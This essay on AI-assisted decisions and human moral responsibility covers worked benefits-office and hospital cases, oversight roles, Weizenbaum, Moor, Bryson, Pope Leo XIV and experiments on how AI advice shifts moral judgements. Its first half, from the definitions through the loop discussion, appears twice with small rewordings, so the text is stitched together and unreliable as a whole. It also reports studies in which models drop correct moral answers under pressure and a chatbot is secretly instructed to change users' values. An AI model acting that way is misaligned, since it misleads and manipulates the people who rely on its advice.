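# Using AI to support decisions while people keep final moral responsibility

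## What it means to decide with the help of AI

Decision support is the use of an AI system's output as one input to a decision that a person takes. A loan officer looks at a credit score and then approves or rejects the loan. A doctor reads a program's estimate of a patient's risk and then picks a treatment. Many laws, professional codes and company policies permit AI in this advisory role on the condition that a person takes the decision and answers for the result. That person, who decides the individual case and whose name stands under it, is the decision-maker. Behind her stand the developer, which is the body that builds or supplies the AI system, and the deploying organisation, which puts the system to use in its own decisions. (In the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, the terms are "provider" and "deployer".)

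AI outputs come in several forms, and they differ in how much of the work they leave to the decision-maker:

- A score puts a number on a case. Judges in several US states see an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend before they decide on parole or a sentence.
- A ranking puts cases in order. A recruiter gets 300 job applicants sorted by fit and starts reading from the top.
- A summary shortens the material. A hospital doctor gets one page in place of ten years of notes.
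- A recommendation proposes a particular decision in a particular case. The 1970s program MYCIN, as Moor described in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), asked a physician for laboratory results and the patient's allergies and then proposed a drug for the infection.
- A draft decision is a finished text that lacks only a signature, such as a letter that refuses a housing grant and gives the reasons.

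The line between advising and deciding is not always clear. Even a summary, which seems the mildest form of help, may leave out a fact that the decision-maker then never sees. A score can nearly settle a case before a person considers it. In a ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, as Baum and Laux note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026).

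### A benefits office

In this invented example, a benefits office decides 2,000 applications a month. An AI system recommends granting or refusing each one, and a caseworker sees the recommendation next to the file and signs a decision. A recommendation or decision is right if it matches what the benefit rules require on the full facts. The AI's recommendations are right in 90% of cases, and caseworkers working without the AI are right in 85%.

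The numbers show why the arrangement is awkward. Of 2,000 cases a month, the AI's recommendations are wrong in 200, and the caseworkers alone would be wrong in 300. If the caseworkers signed every recommendation, the office would make 100 fewer mistakes a month than it did before it had the AI, but 200 people a month would get a wrong decision signed by someone who had not really considered it. A caseworker can override a recommendation by deciding differently, but this can correct a mistake only in the 200 cases where the AI is wrong, and it turns a right answer into a wrong one in any of the other 1,800.

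An outsider can learn very little from a signature about how much the signer contributed to a decision. Most versions of the rule are meant to ensure meaningful human involvement, in which a person takes an active part in the decision and can change it, rather than only signing off formally. One reason people sign off without being meaningfully involved is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite evidence against it.

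### Who is responsible, and in what sense

"Responsible" has at least five meanings in this area, and people often switch between them when arguing about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists several of them as notions that overlap with moral responsibility. An invented hospital case shows how they differ.

A hospital uses a program that recommends doses of a blood thinner. After an update, the program treats some weights in pounds as if they were kilograms. A junior doctor signs off one of the resulting doses, and the patient bleeds badly. The doctor is causally responsible, since the patient would not have had that dose without her signature. The ward pharmacist had role responsibility, the set of duties that comes with a post, because his job was to check every dose against the patient's weight. He missed this one. The manager in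 charge of the software had read two reports of the fault and left the program running because a shutdown would have been inconvenient. She is morally responsible, meaning that she can justifiably be blamed. The medical director had never heard of the fault, but he is accountable, meaning that he has a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences, in this case a regulator that can close the service. The hospital, as a legal body, is liable, meaning that it has a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it, and it pays the patient compensation.

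In real cases, responsibility is seldom easy to assign. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them eventually died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the accidents to software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator testified that she had got used to ignoring the machine's cryptic error messages because there were so many and most had nothing to do with safety. The investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, because no one failure would necessarily have been fatal without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Even so, many of the people involved could have acted differently.

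### The two conditions: influence and knowledge

Is the junior doctor in the invented case to blame as well? Philosophers usually answer such questions with two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats as each necessary and together sufficient. The person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have known, in the relevant sense, what she was doing. (Some writers list three conditions, because they split control into having a causal influence on the outcome and being free to choose.)

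In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing, and it seems wrong to blame him. But if he made that mistake because he threw away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button, his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers think such ignorance does not fully excuse him.

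To be blamed, John is usually thought to need some knowledge of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may come of it, and what else he could do. Each requirement is open to dispute, and the most practical dispute is whether the knowledge must be in his mind at the time. A caseworker might learn in training that the AI often misjudges the income of self-employed people, then fail to think of it on a busy afternoon and sign a wrong refusal for a self-employed plumber. On the strict view, which requires the knowledge to be in her mind, she was ignorant of what mattered at that moment and has at least the beginnings of an excuse. On the looser view, stored knowledge is enough, so she has no excuse. The looser view fits ordinary judgments better, since we do blame a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy. The strict view would also let people avoid blame simply by not thinking about what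 they do.

AI can make both conditions harder to meet. A 2016 investigation of a risk score used in American courts found that judges did not fully understand how the program calculated its probabilities, partly because the method was a trade secret. A judge who uses the score as one of her reasons for a sentence knows whom she is sending to prison but not how good a reason the score is. Whether her ignorance excuses her depends, as with John, on whether she could have found out and whether it was her job to try.

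*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's influence over a decision affects how responsible they feel. In the study, 274 people watched ten videos of a self-flying delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject all the options. A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six available, depending on the group. In the last flight every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility. Those with only one action left felt less morally responsible than the other groups. They also reported a weaker causal link to the crash and less knowledge of the situation. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

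These are feelings of responsibility, which can be mistaken, and the participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake. Still, the drop came where the control condition would lead one to expect it, when people had no choice left to make. However, the single-action group also made the best decisions in the nine earlier flights, so the design that left people with the least responsibility also kept the most drones in the air.

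Some philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a system causes harm but everyone involved had too little influence or knowledge to be fairly blamed. The opposite danger is that someone is blamed for a system's failure that they had little control over. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Engineers and lawyers have terms for the roles people can play in overseeing an AI system. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) takes three of these from the European Union's 2019 guidelines and illustrates them with examples from clinical trials. With a human "in the loop", a person takes an active part in the system's decisions, as when a researcher checks the AI's selection of trial participants. With a human "on the loop", the system runs by itself while a person monitors it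 and steps in when needed. For example, software processes routine reports of minor side effects and passes difficult ones to staff. With a human "in command", people keep ultimate authority over the system and its objectives.

Writers use these terms inconsistently. Kandikatla and Radeljić's example of "in command" is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects the AI's safety predictions, which is hard to distinguish from their example of "in the loop". Other writers apply "in the loop" both to someone who labels training data and to a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring program.

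Baum and Laux propose replacing the picture of a loop with a causal question: would a decision still be made if this person did nothing? If not, her role is constitutive, meaning that every decision requires her to act, and they compare her to a gate. If the process would finish without her but she could stop or change it, her role is corrective, and they compare her to a switch.

In the benefits office, the difference can come down to one setting. Suppose no letter leaves until a caseworker signs it. If she is ill and nobody covers for her, her applicants wait. Now suppose letters leave at five o'clock unless she stops them. She has the same screen, the same files and the same power to prevent a wrong refusal, but if she is ill and nobody covers for her, every recommendation becomes a decision. An older, widely cited ten-step scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring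 steps, which implies that the second is only slightly more automated. Judging by this example, I think Baum and Laux are right that the two differ in kind.

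## What it means to decide with the help of AI

Decision support is the use of an AI system's output as one input to a decision that a person takes. A loan officer looks at a credit score and then approves or rejects the loan. A doctor reads a program's estimate of a patient's risk and then picks a treatment. Many laws, professional codes and company policies permit AI in this advisory role on the condition that a person takes the decision and answers for the result. That person, who decides the individual case and whose name stands under it, is the decision-maker. Behind her stand the developer, which is the body that builds or supplies the AI system, and the deploying organisation, which puts the system to use in its own decisions. (In the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, the terms are "provider" and "deployer".)

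AI outputs come in several forms, and they differ in how much of the work they leave to the decision-maker:

- A score puts a number on a case. Judges in several US states see an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend before they decide on parole or a sentence.
- A ranking puts cases in order. A recruiter gets 300 job applicants sorted by fit and starts reading from the top.
- A summary shortens the material. A hospital doctor gets one page in place of ten years of notes.
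- A recommendation proposes a particular decision in a particular case. The 1970s program MYCIN, as Moor described in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), asked a physician for laboratory results and the patient's allergies and then proposed a drug for the infection.
- A draft decision is a finished text that lacks only a signature, such as a letter that refuses a housing grant and gives the reasons.

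Advising and deciding are harder to separate than this list suggests. Even a summary, seemingly the mildest form of support, can leave out a fact that the decision-maker may then never learn. A score can largely determine the outcome before anyone considers the case. Baum and Laux note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) that the EU's Court of Justice, in a ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

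### A benefits office

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office decides 2,000 applications a month. An AI system recommends granting or refusing each application, and a caseworker sees the recommendation next to the file and signs a decision. The recommendation is right in 90% of cases, meaning it matches what the benefit rules require given the full facts. Caseworkers who work without the AI are right in 85%.

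The arrangement is awkward even though the AI makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. Its recommendations are wrong in 200 cases a month, while the caseworkers alone would be wrong in 300. If the caseworkers signed every recommendation, the office would make 100 fewer mistakes a month than it did before it had the AI, but 200 people a month would get a wrong decision signed by someone who had not really considered it. Caseworkers can override a recommendation, but doing so corrects a mistake only if the case is one of those 200, and it introduces a mistake in any of the other 1,800.

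An outsider can learn very little from a signature about how much the signer contributed to a decision. People who write rules for AI-assisted decisions usually want meaningful human involvement, which means that a person takes an active part in the decision and can change it, rather than just formally signing off. One reason people sign off without being meaningfully involved is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite evidence against it.

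### Who is responsible, and in what sense

"Responsible" has at least five meanings in this area, and people often switch between them when arguing about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists several of them as notions that overlap with moral responsibility. A hypothetical hospital case shows how the meanings differ.

A hospital uses a program that recommends doses of a blood thinner. After an update, the program treats some weights in pounds as if they were kilograms. A junior doctor signs off on one of the resulting doses, and the patient bleeds badly. The doctor is causally responsible, since the patient would not have had that dose without her signature. The ward pharmacist had role responsibility, the duties that come with a post, because his job was to check every dose against the patient's weight. He missed this one. The manager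 in charge of the software bears moral responsibility, which means she is open to justified blame, because she had read two reports of the fault and left the program running to avoid an inconvenient shutdown. The medical director had never heard of the fault, but he has accountability, a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences, in this case a regulator that can close the service. The hospital, as a legal body, has liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it, and pays the patient compensation.

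In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the accidents to software errors, inadequate testing, a poorly designed interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator testified that she had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to safety, that she tended to ignore them. Two investigators, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, because no one failure would necessarily have been fatal without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Even so, many of the people involved could have acted differently.

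### Influence and knowledge

Is the junior doctor in the invented case to blame as well? Philosophers usually answer such questions with two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents as each necessary and together sufficient. The person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have known, in the relevant sense, what she was doing. (Some writers list three conditions, because they split control into having a causal influence on the outcome and being free to choose.)

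In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing, and it seems wrong to blame him. But if he made that mistake because he threw away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button, his ignorance is his own fault. Most philosophers think such ignorance does not excuse him, or at least not fully.

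Philosophers usually list four things John might have to know to be blamed: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may come of it, and what else he could do. They dispute the details of each, and whether the knowledge must be in his mind at the time. Suppose a caseworker learned in training that the AI often misjudges the income of self-employed people, but on a busy afternoon she doesn't think of it and signs a wrong refusal for a self-employed plumber. On the strict view, she was ignorant of what mattered at that moment and has at least part of an excuse, while on the looser view stored knowledge is enough and she has none. The looser view fits ordinary judgments better, since most people would blame a babysitter who forgets the child's allergy. The strict view also means people could escape blame simply by not thinking about what they do.

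AI can weaken both knowledge and influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing recounts a 2016 investigation of a risk score used in American courts, which found that judges did not fully understand how the program calculated its probabilities, partly because the method was proprietary. Such a judge knows that she is passing sentence and on whom, but not how good one of her reasons is. Whether her ignorance excuses her depends, as with John, on whether she could have found out and whether it was her job to try.

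Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied influence directly in *Don't blame me*. They had 274 people watch ten videos of a self-flying delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. In the last flight every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility. Those with one action left felt less morally responsible than everyone else. They also reported a weaker causal link to the crash and less knowledge of the situation. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups with two, four and six actions.

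These are feelings of responsibility, which can be mistaken, and the participants were recruited online with no real drone at stake. Still, the drop came where the control condition would predict it, when participants had no choice left to make. In the nine earlier flights, however, the single-action group also made the best decisions and kept the most drones in the air, even though its design left people the least to answer for.

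Some philosophers see a responsibility gap when a system causes harm and everyone involved had too little influence or knowledge to be fairly blamed. The opposite danger is that a person takes the blame for a system's failure that they had little control over. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Engineers and lawyers have their own terms for people's roles in relation to an AI system. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) takes three from the European Union's 2019 guidelines and illustrates them with clinical trials. A human "in the loop" takes an active part in the system's decisions, as when a researcher checks the AI's selection of trial participants. A human "on the loop" monitors a system that runs by itself and steps in when needed. For example, software processes reports of non-serious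 side effects and passes the difficult ones to staff. A human "in command" keeps ultimate authority over the system and its objectives.

Writers use these terms loosely. Kandikatla and Radeljić's example of a person "in command" is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects the AI's safety predictions, but this is hard to distinguish from their example of a person "in the loop". Other writers apply "in the loop" both to someone who labels training data and to a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring program.

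Baum and Laux propose to look past the metaphor of a loop and ask a causal question, namely whether the process would still produce a decision if the person did nothing. If it would not, her role is constitutive, meaning that every decision requires her act, and they compare her to a gate. If the process would finish without her but she could stop or change it, her role is corrective, and they compare her to a switch.

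In a benefits office, the difference between approving and vetoing an AI system's recommendations can come down to one setting. If no letter leaves until a caseworker signs it, her applicants wait when she is ill and nobody covers for her. If letters leave at five o'clock unless she stops them, she has the same screen, files and power to prevent a wrong refusal, but on the day she is ill every recommendation becomes a decision without her review. An older scale of automation puts approval and veto on neighbouring steps, as if a veto were only slightly more automated. This example suggests that Baum and Laux are right to see a difference in kind.

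Requiring a person to approve each decision guarantees little by itself. Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as constitutive of the decision, however routine, even when a caseworker clicks "approve" on every file unread. But they deny that she oversees anything, because an overseer must have the preparation and the position to watch the process, step in, and so substantially reduce its risks. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read it as requiring a person in the chain. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. On Baum and Laux's account, a well-prepared supervisor under Article 14 may protect applicants better than a careless signatory whose presence satisfies the wording of Article 22.

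An office can separate the job of deciding cases from the job of overseeing the AI system. Caseworkers sign each decision, while a team leader who signs none of them monitors the pattern of refusals and can suspend the system. One person can also do both jobs, but Baum and Laux warn that someone who has to keep a process moving may become too involved in it to doubt it.

All this assumes that somebody can look at a decision at some point. That may not be possible with AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps on their own. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies and declines minor requests, dozens of items an hour. She gains nothing by delegating if she approves every message, but an occasional glance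 over the log will catch some harms only after they have happened. So they propose that she decide beforehand what the agent may do, what it must not do and when it must hand a matter to her, and revise these terms as she inspects the results. They hold that she must answer for what the agent does even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

### Early statements of the rule

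The idea that people should keep certain decisions for themselves is much older than present-day AI. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was disturbed that users believed it was intelligent. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments but argued that nobody ought to give them such tasks, because even a correct verdict would rest on grounds that no human being should accept. He concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). Weizenbaum used "deciding" for what a program can compute and "choosing" for what comes out of judgment, a distinction central to Just Tech's short summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*.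 His objection is to handing the task to a computer, whereas a judge who reads a risk score still makes the decision, at least formally.

A famous slide, usually credited to IBM in 1979, reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and "therefore a computer must never make a management decision", but its origin is uncertain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 Twitter post. The person who posted it said that the page came from internal IBM training, and later that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and could not find it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's website, credits the sentence to "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but this is weak confirmation when the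 company's archive has no copy. The page may well be genuine, though the evidence for its date and origin is a photograph and the word of the person who posted it.

The reasoning on the slide also has a gap. A computer's inability to answer for a decision means it should not decide only if nobody else could answer in its place, and a company can answer for what its machines do. The philosopher Moor took roughly this line in an article published that same year, 1979. He separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it, which comes from authority and position. He treated computers' ability as a matter of evidence, and thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence, since a doctor from outside a community may still be its best doctor. He thought the amount of power computers are given should depend on what would serve human goals. He also doubted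 that people should always be able to override a computer. If computers drove cars far more safely than people did, and accidents rose sharply whenever a passenger took over, he saw a strong moral case for removing the override.

Moor's one absolute limit was that computers should never decide humanity's basic goals and values. For other decisions, he wanted people to keep asking how competent the computer is, what evidence there is of its competence, and why a computer should make the decision instead of a person. He wrote that a computer may be causally responsible for its decisions but is not legally or morally responsible for them, so people have a duty to keep asking these questions. He warned that strong pressures, such as economic incentives, could easily undermine that duty.

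## Whether AI can be a moral authority or only a tool

Moor held that a computer could be competent to make a decision without being morally responsible for it. People who call AI "only a tool" usually draw a stricter conclusion from that lack of responsibility. They seldom spell the argument out, but it goes roughly like this:

1. To have authority over what is right, an adviser must be a moral agent, with a conscience or at least the ability to answer for its advice.
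2. AI systems have no conscience and cannot answer for anything.
3. So AI systems have no authority over what is right.
4. Advice from a source without authority can inform a moral judgement but cannot settle it.
5. So a person has to settle the moral questions in a decision, whatever the AI's output was.

A moral agent is someone who can act for moral reasons and whom others can fairly hold to them. "Authority" is harder to define because it can mean different things. A bathroom scale has authority about weight in the sense that it is sensible to believe its reading, and it doesn't need to be a moral agent for that. A judge has authority in the sense that her ruling settles the matter, and a higher court can make her justify it. The argument that AI can't be a moral authority because it isn't a moral agent is strong if authority means the judge's kind. But an adviser can have the scale's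 kind without being an agent, so in that sense AI's authority depends on how reliable it is on moral questions.

Suppose the benefits office has paid a cleaner £1,800 too much through its own mistake, and she has spent the money. The rules let a caseworker waive the debt if repayment would be "unfair", but don't define that word. Someone who knew every rule and every fact would still have to make a moral judgement. According to the tool argument, an AI can help with that judgement but cannot make it for the caseworker.

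### Bryson and the principles of robotics

In 2010 a group of British academics drafted five principles for people who design, build and use robots. Two public research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), put the principles online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues published them formally in *Principles of robotics* (2017). The second principle, as quoted in History of Information's *Ethical principles for Designers, Builders and Users of Robots*, begins: "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Robots are tools designed to achieve human goals."

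Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist in the group, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the academics agreed to a striking degree about the greatest moral hazard. Robots have charisma, and many people are eager to see themselves in them. Companies and governments could exploit the resulting confusion by presenting a machine as responsible for human lives, or even as a substitute for human lives. The group therefore addressed its rules to people, whereas Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics told robots how to behave. Bryson describes the first three principles as corrections to Asimov's laws.

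In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson argues that societies must choose whether to treat AI systems as moral agents. They cannot discover the answer, because they keep remaking both their artefacts and their ethics. She recommends treating an AI system like any other possession, since doing otherwise would bring substantial disadvantages and little or no benefit. Its owner or operator then remains responsible for what it does, or its manufacturer if it malfunctions.

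On this view, AI cannot be held responsible for anything, however much the technology improves, because responsibility does not depend on how well a model reasons. But this is a policy that a society could reverse. The policy also leaves open whether a model's moral advice is good.

Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics commentary on safety, robots as products, and responsibility*, pointed out that if people are responsible and robots are not, replacing a person with a robot means replacing a responsible agent with a machine that is responsible for nothing. A caseworker who judged whether a repayment was unfair could be asked to explain her decision. If software now makes that judgement, somebody has to take over the duty to explain it, and calling the software a tool doesn't determine who that should be.

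### Leo XIV's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV gave a religious version of the argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter on Catholic teaching) of May 2026. He writes that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain and do not mature through relationships. He says they have no conscience because they do not judge right and wrong, see what is ultimately at stake in a situation or bear responsibility for the consequences. They may simulate empathy, but they do not understand what they produce. He still thinks AI can be a valuable tool, provided human intelligence, "with its conscience and freedom", guides it and sets its limits.

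Leo's version is easier to dispute than Bryson's because it rests on claims about what AI systems and people are, rather than on a choice. A reader who doesn't share his view of the human person may not accept that moral judgement needs a body or a history of relationships, and nobody has a good test for whether a system has experiences. Leo also warns that statements about AI go out of date quickly and that its designers have only a limited understanding of how it works. But his point about responsibility doesn't depend on whether AI has inner experience, and on responsibility he and Bryson reach much the same conclusion.

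Leo also gives a reason for keeping people in charge that the robotics principles lack. He fears that institutions will hand over decisions about jobs, credit and public services to systems without compassion, mercy, forgiveness or the hope that people can change. If an algorithm in effect decides who is worthy and nobody is responsible for the judgement, exclusion looks neutral and is hard to object to. This concern applies directly to the cleaner's case, because the caseworker has to decide whether to forgive a debt.

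One could reply that people forgive unevenly. A caseworker may find it easier to forgive someone who cries in her office than someone who writes an angry letter, and the angry claimant might prefer a consistent machine.

### Moral advice without a moral agent

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) argue that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack facts, judge with bias or are too weak-willed to act on their judgement. For example, someone who cares about recycling may throw a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the rubbish goes. They therefore propose software that would give moral advice by taking the user's moral principles, gathering the relevant facts and ranking her options by how well they fit those principles.

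The artificial advisor is modeled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, can consider them all at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer was meant to give everyone the same answer, whereas the advisor's answers depend on the user and have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

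Software can give useful moral advice without being a moral agent, at least when the user has already chosen the principles. It then needs no authority over those principles, and it doesn't need a conscience to find relevant facts, such as where a bin gets emptied. Much everyday moral advice is like this. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, have a similar hope for decisions about who receives a kidney transplant, where they think AI could help with people's ignorance, confusion and bias.

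The harder cases arise when the user's principles are bad or she is unsure of them. An advisor that only applied its user's principles would serve a psychopath as well as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore build in basic "moral filters", with a pool of moral experts to consult, so that the software never advised, say, killing or stealing. They accept that it would then give poor advice in the rare cases where either is justified. But the software would then apply some principles that its user didn't choose, and the experts would have authority over her that she may not know about. Leo has a related worry about efforts to align AI with human values. He writes that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few", and he wants open debate about the ethical frameworks that developers use.

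Giubilini and Savulescu also welcome advice that the user finds hard to accept. Suppose the software advises a committed utilitarian, who thinks she should do whatever produces the most good overall, to give away half her income. She might give a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Even incorrect advice can prompt this back-and-forth between principles and particular judgements, which philosophers call the search for reflective equilibrium.

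Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that an AI could help someone see a moral point without having any beliefs or expertise of its own. In one of their examples, Rahij points at the window instead of telling Sonja that it is raining, so she can see for herself and doesn't have to trust him. In another, Rahij has a running joke that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake, even though Rahij knew nothing about her statistics.

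They call a system built to be obeyed an authority machine, and one built to make users think an inspiration machine. They prefer the second because someone who defers on a moral question may get the right answer without understanding it, and then not know what to do in a new case. She also leaves moral thinking to others and gets no practice at it. They think Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would encourage deference too, since users may feel that their moral work is done once they have entered their principles. They favour a "Socratic" advisor that asks questions.

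All of this concerns what makes the user a better moral agent. The cleaner mostly wants to know whether she owes £1,800, and a caseworker who copied a wise answer would serve her better than one who thought hard and got it wrong. But a caseworker who doesn't understand the answer will struggle to explain it to her, or to notice when the next case is different.

### How good the advice is

If AI's moral advice were reliably excellent, it might deserve to be trusted the way people trust a scale. There is some evidence that people think highly of it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that American participants rated GPT-4o's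 advice slightly above that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes *The New York Times*'s ethics column.

Readers who rate AI advice highly may partly be rewarding good prose. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a pilot comparison of GPT-4 with Appiah in autumn 2023. Researchers gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate, so that style would not decide which advice seemed more useful. Even with such precautions, ratings measure how advice strikes people, not whether it is right, and contested questions have no agreed answers to check it against.

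Researchers can at least check whether a model's verdicts are stable, and in one study many were not. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers kept the moral conflict in a story the same but varied how they told it and how they asked for a judgement, for example with the verdict first or the explanation first. How they asked changed more verdicts than anything else they varied, and in many cases it determined whether the model blamed the narrator or cleared her.

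In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or a majority favoured a certain answer, without giving a reason. On factual questions, this pressure corrected 40% of wrong answers and made 32% of right ones wrong, so the models were at least somewhat selective. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. If a caseworker mentions that her manager favours repayment, a model might therefore simply agree with the manager.

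The findings have limits. The strongest of the nine models, GPT-4o, is now well out of date. An answer counted as right if it matched the label in a published set of moral questions, and before any pressure the models matched the labels only half the time, no better than chance. A score that low raises doubts about the test as well as the models. Even so, a model whose moral judgments changed with the wording of the question would not have much moral authority.

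### Influence without authority

The word "tool" can also mislead by suggesting that AI does not influence its user's judgement. Leo calls AI a tool but rejects that suggestion. He writes that every technical tool embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise, and how to classify people. He considers a system that excludes people without the possibility of appeal more than a tool "to be used well", because its criteria are already wrong. In the benefits office, a screen that shows the size of the cleaner's debt but not whose mistake caused it biases the caseworker's judgement of fairness from the start.

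*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) measured a more direct kind of influence in an online experiment with 1,269 participants in May 2023. Each participant read about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. They then read advice that ChatGPT had produced in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five, and judged whether pushing the stranger would be right. The researchers removed the supporting argument for some participants, and told some that the advice came from "a moral advisor". The table shows how many participants judged it right to push.

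| Stated source | Argument included | After advice for the sacrifice | After advice against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | no | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | no | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice had a very large effect, while the argument and the stated source made no significant difference. When the advice came with an argument, participants who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority at 2.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, while those who followed the "moral advisor" rated theirs at 3.19. Krügel and colleagues suspect that participants followed the advice because any advice offers a way out of an unpleasant dilemma. If so, a notice on the caseworker's screen that AI is only a tool probably wouldn't protect her much from its influence.

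The experiment had no group without advice, so the figures compare people given opposite advice and don't measure how far either piece of advice moved people from their own view. The chatbot answers are also out of date. Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT has since learned to recognise the trolley problem and no longer takes a side.

Reasons did matter in a later experiment, where people conformed more to an AI that explained its answers. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had 165 people in Russia judge 18 dilemmas, 12 of which came with scripted answers that went against common moral opinion. One group heard the answers from six actors on a video call, and another heard them from a robotic voice that participants took for an AI. A third group heard the same voice add a sentence or two of philosophical justification, and a control group heard no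 answers. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the group with the unexplained AI scored 1.56, the group with the AI that gave reasons 1.23 and the group with the actors 1.12. The difference between the last two groups was not significant.

People seemed to give in to the actors only in public. In the group with actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from what participants wrote privately, compared with under 3% in either AI group. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's minds, whereas the actors mostly changed what people said aloud. That may be right, but the comparison groups had only about 40 people each. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the scripted answers favoured strict moral rules or saving the most lives, so it is hard to know in which direction anyone moved.

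Two other studies from 2026 looked at whether such changes last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating in the lenient condition fell from 7.5 before the chat to 7.0 straight after it and 6.8 at the return. For the 26 who also had scenarios in the strict condition, the average in that condition rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

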